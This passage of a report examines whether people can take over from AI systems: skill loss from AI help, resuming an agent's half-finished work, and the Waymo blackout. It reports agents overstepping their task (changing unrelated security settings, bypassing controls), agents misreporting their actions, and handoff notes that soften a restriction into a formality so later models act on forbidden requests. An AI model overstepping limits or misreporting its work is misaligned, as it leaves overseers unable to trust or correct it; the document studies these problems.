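The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69% on the quiz, as good as the group without AI. People who handed over all the code finished about three and a half minutes faster than the group without AI but scored nearly 30 points lower. These groups are tiny, though, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may already have been better at learning.

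*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes stronger evidence that the type of help matters, from a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better than a control group while they had it, then 17% worse on an exam without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam. The researchers decided who got which version, so differences between the students cannot easily explain this result.

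### When people kept what they had gained

Some people who lose an AI assistant do as well as people who never had one, or better. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a company's problem from several documents and write to their boss about it, some with AI and some without. Everyone then answered questions about the case without AI, including one about its root cause. Those who had used AI did no worse than the rest, and the less educated among them did slightly better (by 0.17 standard deviations).

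The follow-up was about the same case, so it measured whether people understood work they had just done with AI, much as an operator must understand work already under way. The average covers a large difference among people who got a lot of help from the AI. Those who spent little time on the task handed in answers as good as those of people who spent longer, but in the follow-up they scored only 0.07 standard deviations above people who had used little AI and little time. The slower group scored 0.73 above that comparison group. Time spent is a crude measure of thought, but someone reading only the submitted answers could not have told the two groups apart.

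Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose software suggested replies to customers. When technical faults cut off the suggestions, the agents were still more productive than before they had the AI, especially those who had followed its advice most closely. *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, takes this as a sign that the system had not made the workers less skilled.

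This is a serious counterexample, because the outages were unplanned and happened in a real job. The software was trained on the best human agents' conversations, so it showed novices good examples many times a day, and they still had to decide what to send. People may learn much less from a system that completes the work by itself. For this reason, Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did.

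### Good results with AI, poor results alone

An employer choosing a fallback operator will often have only records of work done with AI. Two experiments suggest that such records can mislead.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people put six objects in order using a list of logical clues. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes with help available to two-thirds of them, then alone again. The "AI" was a button that revealed the correct position of one object for a small deduction from the player's points.

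The researchers used everyone's speed and accuracy in the middle phase to predict how they would do alone at the end. People who had used the AI placed 0.22 fewer correct objects a minute than predicted, and the others placed 0.15 more. Of two people who did equally well in the middle phase, the one who had used the AI was therefore likely to place 0.37 fewer correct objects a minute alone, about a tenth of the typical rate. The share of time people spent thinking before asking for help best predicted improvement. The number of requests made no difference once the researchers allowed for initial ability.

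These comparisons are between people who chose to use the AI and people who did not. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is weaker. People offered cheap help improved less than those offered none, but the difference was significant only by a lenient statistical test. At the end they were as accurate as everyone else but slower, taking 112 seconds a puzzle against 92 for people who had never had help. The same slowdown would take the engineer in the earlier example from 25 minutes to about 30, which is all the time available.

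The second experiment, in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), used the board game Othello, which is won by the player with more discs at the end. People played one endgame with a chatbot that had access to the best move, then two similar ones alone. Among the 97 who finished all three, those who did better with the chatbot tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). People who asked the chatbot for the next move tended to finish with more discs in the first endgame and fewer in the other two. Those who explained their own reasoning to the chatbot did better alone.

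One player opened with "where?!", typed "now?" four times, and won with 33 discs after talking to the assistant for just over a minute. Without the assistant, the same player averaged 24. Another player asked it about general principles and lost the first game badly, with 19 discs, but then averaged 36 without it, which tied for the best unaided score in the study.

The correlation is moderate. On average, people who had used the chatbot did about as well alone as 100 people who never had it, so the correlation does not mean that the chatbot made people worse. But when a chatbot can suggest the best move, a high score may mostly show that the player followed its suggestions. An employer who chose a fallback operator for having the best assisted results could therefore choose the wrong person.

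People may also overrate themselves. After the unaided games, those who had used the chatbot rated their own success at 2.95 on a seven-point scale, against 2.51 for those who never had it, although they had not played significantly better. The difference is modest, and both groups' ratings tracked their actual scores about equally well. The player who typed "now?" rated their success 6 with the chatbot and 1 without it. Shen and Tamkin's programmers also had some insight, since those with AI reported learning less than those without, and some said they had been lazy. But these people had just tried the task alone or knew how little they had done, and a worker who has not tried in months has less to judge by.

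### From a short session to a job

Nearly everyone in these experiments used the AI for less than an hour, and most took the test immediately afterward. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review, points out that a drop in performance right after the AI is removed may reflect lower motivation or the change in conditions. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) likewise warns that the experiments alone do not show a lasting loss of skill.

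The few longer studies have mixed results. Fan describes an experiment by Barcaui in which 120 people studied with or without a chatbot and took a surprise test 45 days later. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. But in a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations.

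Evidence from ordinary use is more worrying. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. Students spent less time on problems that AI could easily answer. Their unsupervised scores rose, but they did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so other changes over those years may have contributed.

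The stakes in these studies were also low. Liu and colleagues' participants lost nothing by giving up, and Shen and Tamkin paid everyone the same $150. Wu and colleagues paid for correct answers, and their AI users were slower but no less accurate. An engineer whose company is losing customers would presumably try harder than someone earning a few dollars to solve fraction problems. But none of the participants faced the other difficulties of a real emergency, such as an alarm, a deadline that could cause harm if missed, or a half-finished repair. Most were also novices at the task, so the results are weak evidence about specialists with decades of practice.

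### Lost skill, missing skill and effort

The experiments provide almost no evidence about losing an old skill, because a quarter of an hour is too short for people to forget fractions. An operator who has lost an old skill can at least relearn it quickly, if the halt leaves time for practice.

Reduced effort may be easier to reverse, although the Polish colonoscopy results are a reason for caution. During a halt, it could lead people to wait for the AI instead of working on the problem. An engineer who expects the AI back within the hour might put off a hard diagnosis, and would lose an hour of the available time if the outage lasted all afternoon.

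Takeover is hardest for people who never acquired the skill, because they have nothing to relearn and are attempting the task for the first time. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses "never-skilling" for novices who never become good and "deskilling" for experts who get worse. Fan points out that the distinction applies to each skill separately. Shen and Tamkin's programmers included veterans, but all of them were beginners at Trio, so long experience in a profession does not guarantee that someone can repair a system recently built with AI.

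Staff hired after the AI arrived are the most exposed. If a fifth of a team leaves each year and the replacements have only ever done the job with AI, then after three years about half the team will never have done it by hand:

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

Bainbridge had the same worry about process plants. The change may not show up in the team's results while the AI is running, and the results may even improve, because assistance often helps beginners most. Newcomers can still learn while using an AI, and the customer-support agents did, as did the programmers who asked it to explain. But an employer would have to watch a newcomer do the job without the AI to find out whether they had learned it.

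## What a person inherits when an AI agent is stopped mid-task

An engineer who takes over from an AI agent has to find out what the agent did, even if the engineer has lost none of their skills. A driver who takes over from a self-driving car can mostly ignore what it did earlier, but an AI agent may have edited files, run commands, opened accounts and sent messages, and few of these actions show up where the engineer first looks.

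Some of those actions are also irreversible. An engineer can restore an edited file from an earlier version but cannot recall an email that a customer has read. The record of events may also be hard to use. According to Mitchell and colleagues, a supervisor would have to follow the agent's written reasoning, the tools it picks, the values it passes to them, its plans and its exchanges with other software. Agents produce this material faster than anyone can read it, and it is scattered across components that can change or disappear.

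### A database caught between two homes

In a hypothetical case, a company is moving 40,000 customer accounts from an old database to a new one while customers keep using them. An agent does the work in 80 batches of 500, each taking 30 seconds. For each batch, it locks the accounts so that nobody can change them, copies them, points the company's website at the new copies and removes the locks.

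After almost 26 minutes, an engineer notices that the agent is also changing security settings unrelated to the move, and orders it to stop. The agent is working on batch 52 when the order comes. It stops halfway through batch 53, with 500 accounts locked and 310 of them copied.

Customers in batch 53 can't pay, so the obvious repair is to unlock their accounts. This works because the website still uses the old copies. But the new database now contains 310 copies that will go out of date as soon as customers start paying again. Before restarting anything, the engineer has to know whether the copying program skips accounts that already exist. If it does, the website will switch to the outdated copies when the move finishes, and if it doesn't, the program may create duplicates.

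Going back to the old database is no easier, because the 26,000 customers in the finished batches have been making payments in the new one. If the engineer points the website back at the old database, those payments will disappear from the customers' accounts. The longer the engineer takes to decide, the more payments would be lost.

The agent also scheduled a program to delete the old database at 18:00 and told the finance team that the move would be complete by 17:00, so finance has planned its monthly billing for that evening. Stopping the agent does not cancel the deletion, because a separate program will carry it out.

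| What the successor must establish | In the example | Where to look | Cost of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| What finished | Batches 1 to 52 | Both databases and the website's settings | Recent payments disappear |
| What half-finished | Batch 53, with 500 accounts locked and 310 copied | The old database's list of locks, and a comparison of the copies | Outdated copies replace current ones |
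| What is still queued | Batches 54 to 80, and the deletion at 18:00 | The agent's plan and the scheduling program | The only current copy of 14,000 accounts is lost |
| What others expect | Finance will bill from the new database | Sent messages and tickets | 14,000 customers get no bill or a wrong one |
| What is forbidden | German accounts (batches 60 to 64) must not move until the legal team approves | The original instructions | The company breaks a contract |
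| What else changed | Security settings | The security system's own records | An attacker gets in later |

Users will complain about the locked accounts within minutes. The deletion causes no symptoms until it runs, so an engineer who works from the complaints will miss the more dangerous problem.

Careful engineering makes these answers easier to find. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system of agents that repairs network faults in Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Before an agent changes a device, the agent locks it and the system saves the device's settings. The system also records the inputs, outputs and side effects of every tool the agents use. Each tool must declare whether running it twice gives the same result as running it once, which is what the engineer in the example needed to know about the copying program.

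### Stopping in seconds, resuming in hours

Companies have become good at stopping agents quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks models across the company's research infrastructure and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. OpenAI designed the system to work even when other systems fail, and to stop the models if Control Room goes down.

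This is a valuable safeguard against a model that is doing harm, but an agent can do a lot in 35 seconds. In the example, a batch takes less time than that, so the engineer gave the order during batch 52 and the agent stopped during batch 53. An engineer who resumes the work from what the screen showed when they gave the order will start from the wrong place.

Resuming the work takes much longer than halting the agent. The practised engineer in the earlier example needed 25 minutes to rescue one batch of locked accounts, about 43 times as long as the 35-second halt, and had no reason to suspect the agent of doing anything else. The time also grows with the amount of work the agent has done, and agents can do a lot. Malik reports that the Azure agents resolve faults about 100 times faster than people did, in minutes instead of hours. They resolve more than 90% of well-understood faults without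 human help.

A hundredfold difference would mean that ten minutes of an agent's work equals nearly 17 hours of a person's. That is probably too high, because the time people took presumably includes waiting for an engineer to respond, and checking work is usually quicker than doing it. Malik, who works at Azure, also doesn't say how many incidents the figures are based on. But even if agents were only ten times as fast, retracing ten minutes of an agent's work step by step would take a person an hour and 40 minutes.

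The speed gap also affects which problems reach people. At Azure, agents pass unfamiliar faults to engineers, along with diagnostic information and suggested actions. The engineers get the faults nobody has written a procedure for, and they get less routine practice, as Bainbridge predicted. Some of these faults leave little time to think, because a network failure can spread within seconds.

### What a record of the work is worth

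*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measured how much a successor gains from knowing what its predecessor did. All of the successors were AI models. The researchers chose 75 real software faults from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test for coding agents, that would each take a person between 15 minutes and 4 hours to fix. An agent running on the Qwen model began each repair. The researchers interrupted it at up to three points: after its first change to the code, after its first test result, and after the first change it made in response to a failed test. This gave them 181 interrupted jobs.

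Another agent then took over each job under four conditions. It received the files as the first agent had left them, either alone or with the full log, a free-form summary or structured notes. The notes had fixed headings, including what had changed, which test ran last, what remained uncertain and what might need reversing.

| What the successor received | Qwen: solved (median steps) | Gemma: solved (median steps) | Devstral: solved (median steps) |
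|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% (99) | 42.5% (49) | 34.3% (175) |
| Files and full log | 52.5% (41) | 49.2% (21) | 49.2% (73) |
| Files and summary | 51.4% (53) | 44.2% (33) | 43.6% (123) |
| Files and structured notes | 50.8% (55) | 43.6% (39) | 44.8% (125) |

*A step is one action by the agent or one response from a tool.*

Every kind of record reduced the median number of steps. The full log cut it by more than half for all three models, and the two kinds of notes cut it by 20% to 46%. The pattern was the same in repeated runs and in runs with other models as the first agent.

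A good record saved successors a lot of rediscovery but seldom turned a failure into a success, and the notes made a clear difference to solve rates only for Devstral. The solve rates also overstate what the successors achieved, because 61 of the 181 jobs already passed all the tests when the first agent stopped. In the 110 jobs that simply needed finishing, successors succeeded 14% to 24% of the time with only the files, and 24% to 28% of the time with whichever record suited each model best.

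The summary did mostly stop successors from breaking finished work. Devstral broke 14 of the 61 jobs that were already correct when it had only the files, but just one when it also had a summary. The summary raised the number of jobs Devstral solved by 17, and 13 of those were jobs it only had to leave alone. The air crews who survived unreliable airspeed also did well by leaving a nearly stable situation as it was. A successor can only do that if it has information about which parts are already right.

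Successor agents that received only the files needed the most steps when the first agent had already failed a test and begun to change its approach, with a median of 122 steps for Qwen and 191 for Devstral. The files don't show which test failed or why the agent made the edits that followed. A person who takes over from a struggling agent will often be in this position.

The full log was the most useful record for the models, but a person would hardly have time to read it. It added about 80,000 characters to a typical successor's starting instructions, while notes added fewer than 3,000. At six characters a word and 240 words a minute, the log would take 55 minutes to read and the notes about two. People would search a log instead of reading it through, so notes that show where to look may help people even more than they helped the models. This is a guess based on the lengths, and confirming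 it would take an experiment with people.

Some notes also omitted important details, such as the exact test command or a warning, and some successors followed the first agent's mistaken interpretation without rechecking it. In one job, only the successor with the full log succeeded, while in another, only the successor with structured notes did, because those notes included the fault, the relevant test and the doubts about the partial repair.

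The experiment leaves out much of what makes a takeover hard. Nothing else changed the code while the successor worked, and no customers were waiting. The models were also fairly small, and stronger ones might reconstruct the missing history more easily. People, too, would presumably work faster with a record, but the size of the benefit could be quite different.

*Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes a monitoring agent that hands failing tasks to a person, along with the original request, any partial results, the state of the task and an explanation of what triggered the handoff. The list is sensible, but Xu's test doesn't show whether this information helps the person taking over. Only 3 of the 517 runs ended in a handoff, and all 517 took 0.06 seconds in total, so no person could have taken part. Neither Xu nor KC and Budathoki measured how people resume an agent's work.

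### How a restriction becomes a suggestion

A handoff note can mention every relevant fact and still mislead the reader about what they may do. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, using AI models and made-up office tasks. In one task, an employee wants to send a summary to an outside company, but the required security approval is missing. One model read the full record and correctly reported that the missing approval ruled out sending. A second model wrote a handoff note in which it called the approval a formality that could wait until afterwards. A third model, which had to choose what to do after seeing the note but not the full policy, acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

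When the note included the full restriction, the models never chose a forbidden action. After several rounds of summarising, the restriction was weaker in 97.2% of the notes, and 31.9% of the runs ended in a forbidden action. Forbidden actions were most common, at 60.8% of runs, when the note left the next agent to sort out the missing approval. The restriction was weaker in 76.7% of those notes.

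These figures don't estimate how often this happens in real offices. Sun and colleagues designed some conditions to create pressure, such as a deadline, and they told the third model to treat the note as authoritative and to let mere caveats pass. A person might know the policy or phone someone who does, but an engineer who takes over at night may know of a restriction only from the agent's summary. In the database example, "do not move German accounts until the legal team approves" could become "legal approval for German accounts is pending", which sounds like a formality.

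Weakened handoff notes are simple to repair. The researchers took 64 notes, most of them weakened, and restored four items: that the action must stop, what is missing, who can supply it and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. It was 7.0% when they left out only the instruction to stop, and still zero when they left out any one of the other items. Telling the third model to check for authorisation worked almost as well (1.6%), but the note remained defective for whoever read it next. Agents that write handoff notes should therefore copy restrictions word for word.

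### Checking the agent's own account

An operator who stops an agent for misbehaving has to check its notes, because whatever caused the misbehavior may also have distorted them. An agent that has misunderstood the system will describe it wrongly even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. A handoff note from Grigorev's agent might well have listed his live database among the duplicates.

Agents also misreport what they have done. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had carried out their work. They found 6,623, of which 679 (10.3%) were about agents giving false accounts of their own actions. One user discovered that an agent had not updated one of the 15 files it reported updating. Another 213 complaints were about false descriptions of the files or systems the agent was working on. The complaints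 show that users run into misreporting without looking for it, but not how often it happens, because people post when something has annoyed them. In the research on concealed failures that Mitchell and colleagues cite, agents invented files or used a different source when they could not reach the intended one.

The best evidence comes from systems the agent could not alter. A database's own history of changes is more reliable than the log kept by the software that runs the agent, because that log may miss what other programs did on the agent's behalf. Both are more reliable than the agent's summary. In the example, comparing the two databases shows what happened to batch 52, whatever the agent wrote about it. The summary is still useful for deciding where to look.

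KC and Budathoki built some of this into their structured notes. A program filled in the facts it could take directly from the files and logs, such as which files had changed and the result of the last test. A model wrote only the interpretation. Someone who distrusts the agent could use the facts and ignore the interpretation.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend routinely checking agents' summaries against the raw logs, and sometimes giving an agent an impossible task, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether it admits failure. An organisation that did this would have some idea, before any emergency, of how far to trust an agent's notes.

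### What supervisors know before the halt

Someone who has followed the agent's work closely has much less to reconstruct. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 about how they supervised coding agents. Most were experienced programmers who used agents every day, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

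The developers put a lot of effort into instructions and plans before the agent started, but they rarely watched it work. They usually reviewed the result afterwards, and many took shortcuts, such as assuming the agent had followed its plan, treating passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimming the output, and trusting the agent when it used tools they did not know. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Others were stricter, and one read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked.

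These shortcuts are often reasonable for finished work, but they fail when an agent stops halfway. Half-finished code may fail its tests only because it is incomplete, so a person can no longer use the tests to tell good work from bad. The plan shows what the agent was supposed to do, which the agent may not have followed. Of the complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected, 763 were about agents that departed from the plan or the expected course.

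Developers also became less familiar with their code. One had to spend a long time working out what the agent had written just to change a font size. Another had found that correcting an agent mid-task didn't get it back on track, so they stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again. One of the users surveyed by Mittal and colleagues likewise threw away all of an agent's changes and redid the repair. Starting again is often the best choice when the work is only a draft, but it isn't possible for someone whose 26,000 customers are already using a new database.

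Dhanorkar and colleagues note that the developers in their study gave agents fairly small tasks, which made close watching less necessary. In longer tasks, a person who hasn't watched the agent has more to reconstruct, but watching is also more tedious.

Regular check-ins might be a workable compromise. In a survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents were worried about losing their understanding of their own code. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two more wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected came up. If the agent stopped, a supervisor who had checked each milestone would only have to reconstruct what happened since the last one. But the survey covered only people's preferences, and neither it nor the paper's interviews measured how often people interrupt agents or how well they carry on afterwards.

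Supervisors may also be slow to notice the failures that matter most. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of 23 kinds of failure. The kinds they rated as more serious, such as bypassing security controls or taking consequential actions without asking, tended to be rated as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Each kind had only 14 to 17 raters, and many of them were imagining a failure they had never encountered. If the ratings are right, people will often stop an agent only after a serious failure has been going on for some time, and they will inherit more damage as a result.

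### Does the design of agents make supervisors worse?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies build agents makes supervision poor, and that supervision gets worse with use: "oversight degrades the overseer." A person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's actions is safe. The agent asks for approval so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve. The loss of skill that Bainbridge described then makes them worse judges of the agent's work.

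Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that an agent did well. Tired people are more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim, so training on approvals could reward agents for writing such summaries, which would make careless approval even easier.

The first part of the argument fits the evidence from cockpits, simulators and interviews with the developers. The feedback loop through training is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues support it with research showing that people prefer chatbots that flatter them, but they do not show that any agent has changed in this way.

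They propose six groups of remedies, most of them borrowed from research on older kinds of automation.

| Remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | People record their own decision before they see the agent's; the agent waits for explicit verification before a consequential step |
| Better choice of what needs approval | The agent works freely within set limits; people review related changes together |
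| Monitoring of the supervisors | Managers plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and watch for reviews that get faster while approvals stay constant |
| Training | People regularly do the work without AI and practise judging an agent's output |
| Workload | Breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts |
| Roles | Reviewers have the right expertise, gain nothing from approving and have no output targets |

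Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could misuse the data, and that a measure tends to lose its value once people are judged by it. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

Most of these remedies are meant to improve approvals, and not all of them would help with a takeover. Reviewing related changes together probably would, because it gives the supervisor a recent and coherent picture of the work. Working in shifts keeps people rested but could make a takeover harder, because each change of shift during a long task means someone new has to learn what the agent has been doing.

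One of the three objections the paper answers is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas people have to follow an agent's actions as they happen. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The survey by Mittal and colleagues gives the objection some support. People who had experienced a kind of failure rated it about half a point easier to notice, on a five-point scale, than people who only thought it plausible. But people know they have experienced a failure only if they noticed it, so the ratings could differ this way even if experience taught them nothing.

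Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they point out that an explanation can be wrong and that people seldom examine one closely. Tools also can't make up for exhaustion or a lack of expertise. The objection is stronger for takeovers than for approvals, because someone facing a half-moved database has much more reason to read an explanation than someone asked to approve a hundredth harmless request. Mittal and colleagues suggest that tools should arrange an agent's actions by goal instead of by time, and back up its report with screenshots or replays. An engineer could use such a display to answer most of the questions in the database example.

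People will need to be able to take over from agents even if developers can make agents reliably do what people want. A perfectly well-behaved agent still stops when its data centre loses power, and it would leave the same 500 accounts locked. Mitchell and colleagues address the broader version of this last objection, that reliable agents will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They also doubt that training on people's approval can make agents this reliable if the people approving are no longer paying attention.

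## When many systems need human help at once

A power cut at a data centre stops every agent running there, so dozens of half-finished jobs may need an engineer in the same minute. Few organisations keep a fallback operator for each system, because on an ordinary day one person can look after many. This arrangement works only while the systems need help at different times. The best-documented case of many systems needing help at once involves driverless taxis in San Francisco.

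### Why a small team is normally enough

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. When a car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it can send a request to a remote assistant, a person who answers a question or suggests a path while the car continues to drive itself. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo disclosed that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one assistant for every 43 cars. An exchange usually lasts seconds, and the assistant then returns to a shared pool for the next request.

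Call centres plan this kind of staffing with the Erlang C formula, which gives the probability that a caller has to wait. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies it to remote drivers. With *N* people on duty, and *A* the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes:

W = (A^N / N!) × N / (N − A)

P(wait) = W / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(N−1)/(N−1)! + W)

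Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, so outsiders have to work with assumed numbers. Suppose each of 3,000 cars asks for help once every 50 minutes and an answer takes 30 seconds. The fleet sends 60 requests a minute, which keep 30 assistants busy on average. With 45 assistants on duty, fewer than 1 request in 100 has to wait, and with 70, the chance of waiting is less than one in a billion.

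Larger fleets appear to need even fewer assistants per car. A fleet of 12,000 cars would keep 120 assistants busy and need 148 on duty to meet the same 1-in-100 standard. That fleet is four times as large but needs only 28 spare assistants instead of 15, because random peaks in requests from one group of cars tend to coincide with lulls in another.

All of this assumes that requests for help are independent. Goodall estimated that if every vehicle in the United States drove itself and needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support them all. He then imagined authorities disabling automated driving around Boston in an emergency lockdown, for example by closing roads on the digital maps the cars use. About 147,000 vehicles are on the road there at any moment. If each needed a remote driver, the Boston area would need nearly eight times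 as many operators as he had estimated for the whole country.

Planners can staff for requests that arrive together, but they lose most of the savings. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) analyzed a system in which one car sends many questions to remote staff at once. They found that the number of staff needed grows in proportion to the size of these batches, but that remote support is still much more efficient than a safety driver in every car. A blackout, however, can produce a far larger batch than any single car does, and a company that staffed for a blackout would have most of its remote staff idle on most days.

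### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo at first cited trade secrets and declined to tell California's utilities regulator how many of its cars had stalled (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*). Three weeks later, it gave the regulator the main figures in a filing (Waymo, 2026).

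Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car may first ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross, and it waits for the answer. Some signals had failed by noon, but Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 PM, requests rose far above their usual level and responses slowed. Some cars waited for answers at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 PM, Waymo suspended the service and hurried to park its cars or return them to depots.

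The cars logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo cautions that some of the stops were caused by traffic jams, other drivers' behaviour or ordinary road conditions rather than dark signals, and that it would have to review each stop to be certain that the car needed help.

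Several later accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), misreported the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Only 829 cars were in the area, so each stopped just under twice on average. Waymo also did not disclose how long the stops lasted, and a car that blocked a street for half an hour before driving on would count as a success in the 96% figure.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo blocked its way, and a fire crew that had to move another Waymo near the burning substation. City staff identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with 6 the Saturday before, and they believe many more went unrecorded.

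The blackout also made the people who would normally deal with a stalled car busier. Emergency operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58% more, most of them unrelated to driverless cars. Dispatchers also made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo's own facilities had begun losing power by about 3 PM. A company that relies on the fire department or a spare depot as backup should ask whether the same event would make them unavailable too.

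### How the queue grows

The rough illustration below uses the staffing that Waymo later disclosed to show how such a queue behaves. The request rates are invented. Waymo may not have had 70 assistants on duty that night, and the 829 cars were probably never all in the area at once.

Seventy assistants who take 30 seconds over each request can clear 140 a minute. Suppose each of the 829 cars asks for help 0.2 times a minute, or once every five minutes, while it is moving. If they all kept moving, they would send 166 requests a minute, which is more than the assistants can answer. Cars therefore start to queue. A car that is standing still sends no new requests, so the queue grows until the cars still moving send exactly 140 a minute:

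moving cars = 140 / 0.2 = 700

standing cars = 829 − 700 = 129

If each moving car asks 0.4 times a minute, only 350 can be moving and about 479 stand still.

| Situation | Requests per moving car per minute | Assistants available | Cars standing still | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.02 | 70 | 8 | 30 seconds |
| Blackout | 0.2 | 70 | 129 | 55 seconds |
| Worse blackout | 0.4 | 70 | 479 | 3 minutes 25 seconds |
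| Blackout, other cities keep 22 assistants busy | 0.2 | 48 | 349 | 3 minutes 38 seconds |
| Worse blackout, other cities keep 22 busy | 0.4 | 48 | 589 | 6 minutes 8 seconds |

Once the assistants are fully occupied, a small change in demand has a large effect. Doubling the request rate from 0.2 to 0.4 almost quadruples the number of stopped cars. A manager who sees 129 stopped cars and answers arriving within a minute might think the situation is under control, even though one more failed substation could cause gridlock.

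The last two rows are closer to reality because Waymo's assistants served its whole fleet. If cars in other cities made requests at the ordinary rate, they would occupy about 22 assistants and leave 48 for San Francisco. In a shared first-come, first-served queue, cars in cities with working traffic lights would also wait behind those in the blackout.

Assistants could clear more requests by handling several cars at once. *Introducing ROADS*, a 2025 study of remote control at road works, found that operators could do this within certain limits, at least when they were alert and rested. In the illustration, assistants who could each handle two cars at once without slowing down would eliminate the queue even at 0.4 requests a minute, if no other city needed help. But a blackout probably makes each request harder. If the average answer took 60 seconds instead of 30, that would have the same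 effect as halving the number of assistants.

The model underestimates how long recovery takes. If the 479 stopped cars needed no more help after this one answer, 70 assistants would free them all in less than four minutes. In San Francisco, however, incident reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended the service. The cars still had to cross dark intersections to get home, and by then some were blocking others. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that freeing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. He also suspects that the industry has poor methods for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, and that these could cause much longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

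### Whether Waymo should have stopped sooner

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once. He said it should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

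Koopman is right about the kind of failure. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its account of the night, that it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages. But during the blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. A rule that makes each car safer can still be dangerous for a fleet, because every extra check takes up time from the same group of people.

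His remedy is sound but might not have been enough. If Waymo had suspended rides when requests surged at about 5 PM, it would have acted 55 minutes sooner, shortly before the ambulance set out at 5:14 PM. But suspending rides does not take cars off the road, and cars on their way back also need help. To keep requests below what 70 people could answer, Waymo would have had to start withdrawing cars earlier, when the size of the blackout was clear but most cars were still operating without help. Few managers would find it easy to give up a busy Saturday's income to prevent a problem that had not yet appeared.

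Waymo says it has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way for staff to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, said that cars told of a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, ABC7 News reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis* (2026). In the illustration, this lowers the request rate, which helps far more than hiring a few more assistants. It also removes a human check when intersections are most chaotic, so its safety depends on how well the cars judge a dark intersection on their own.

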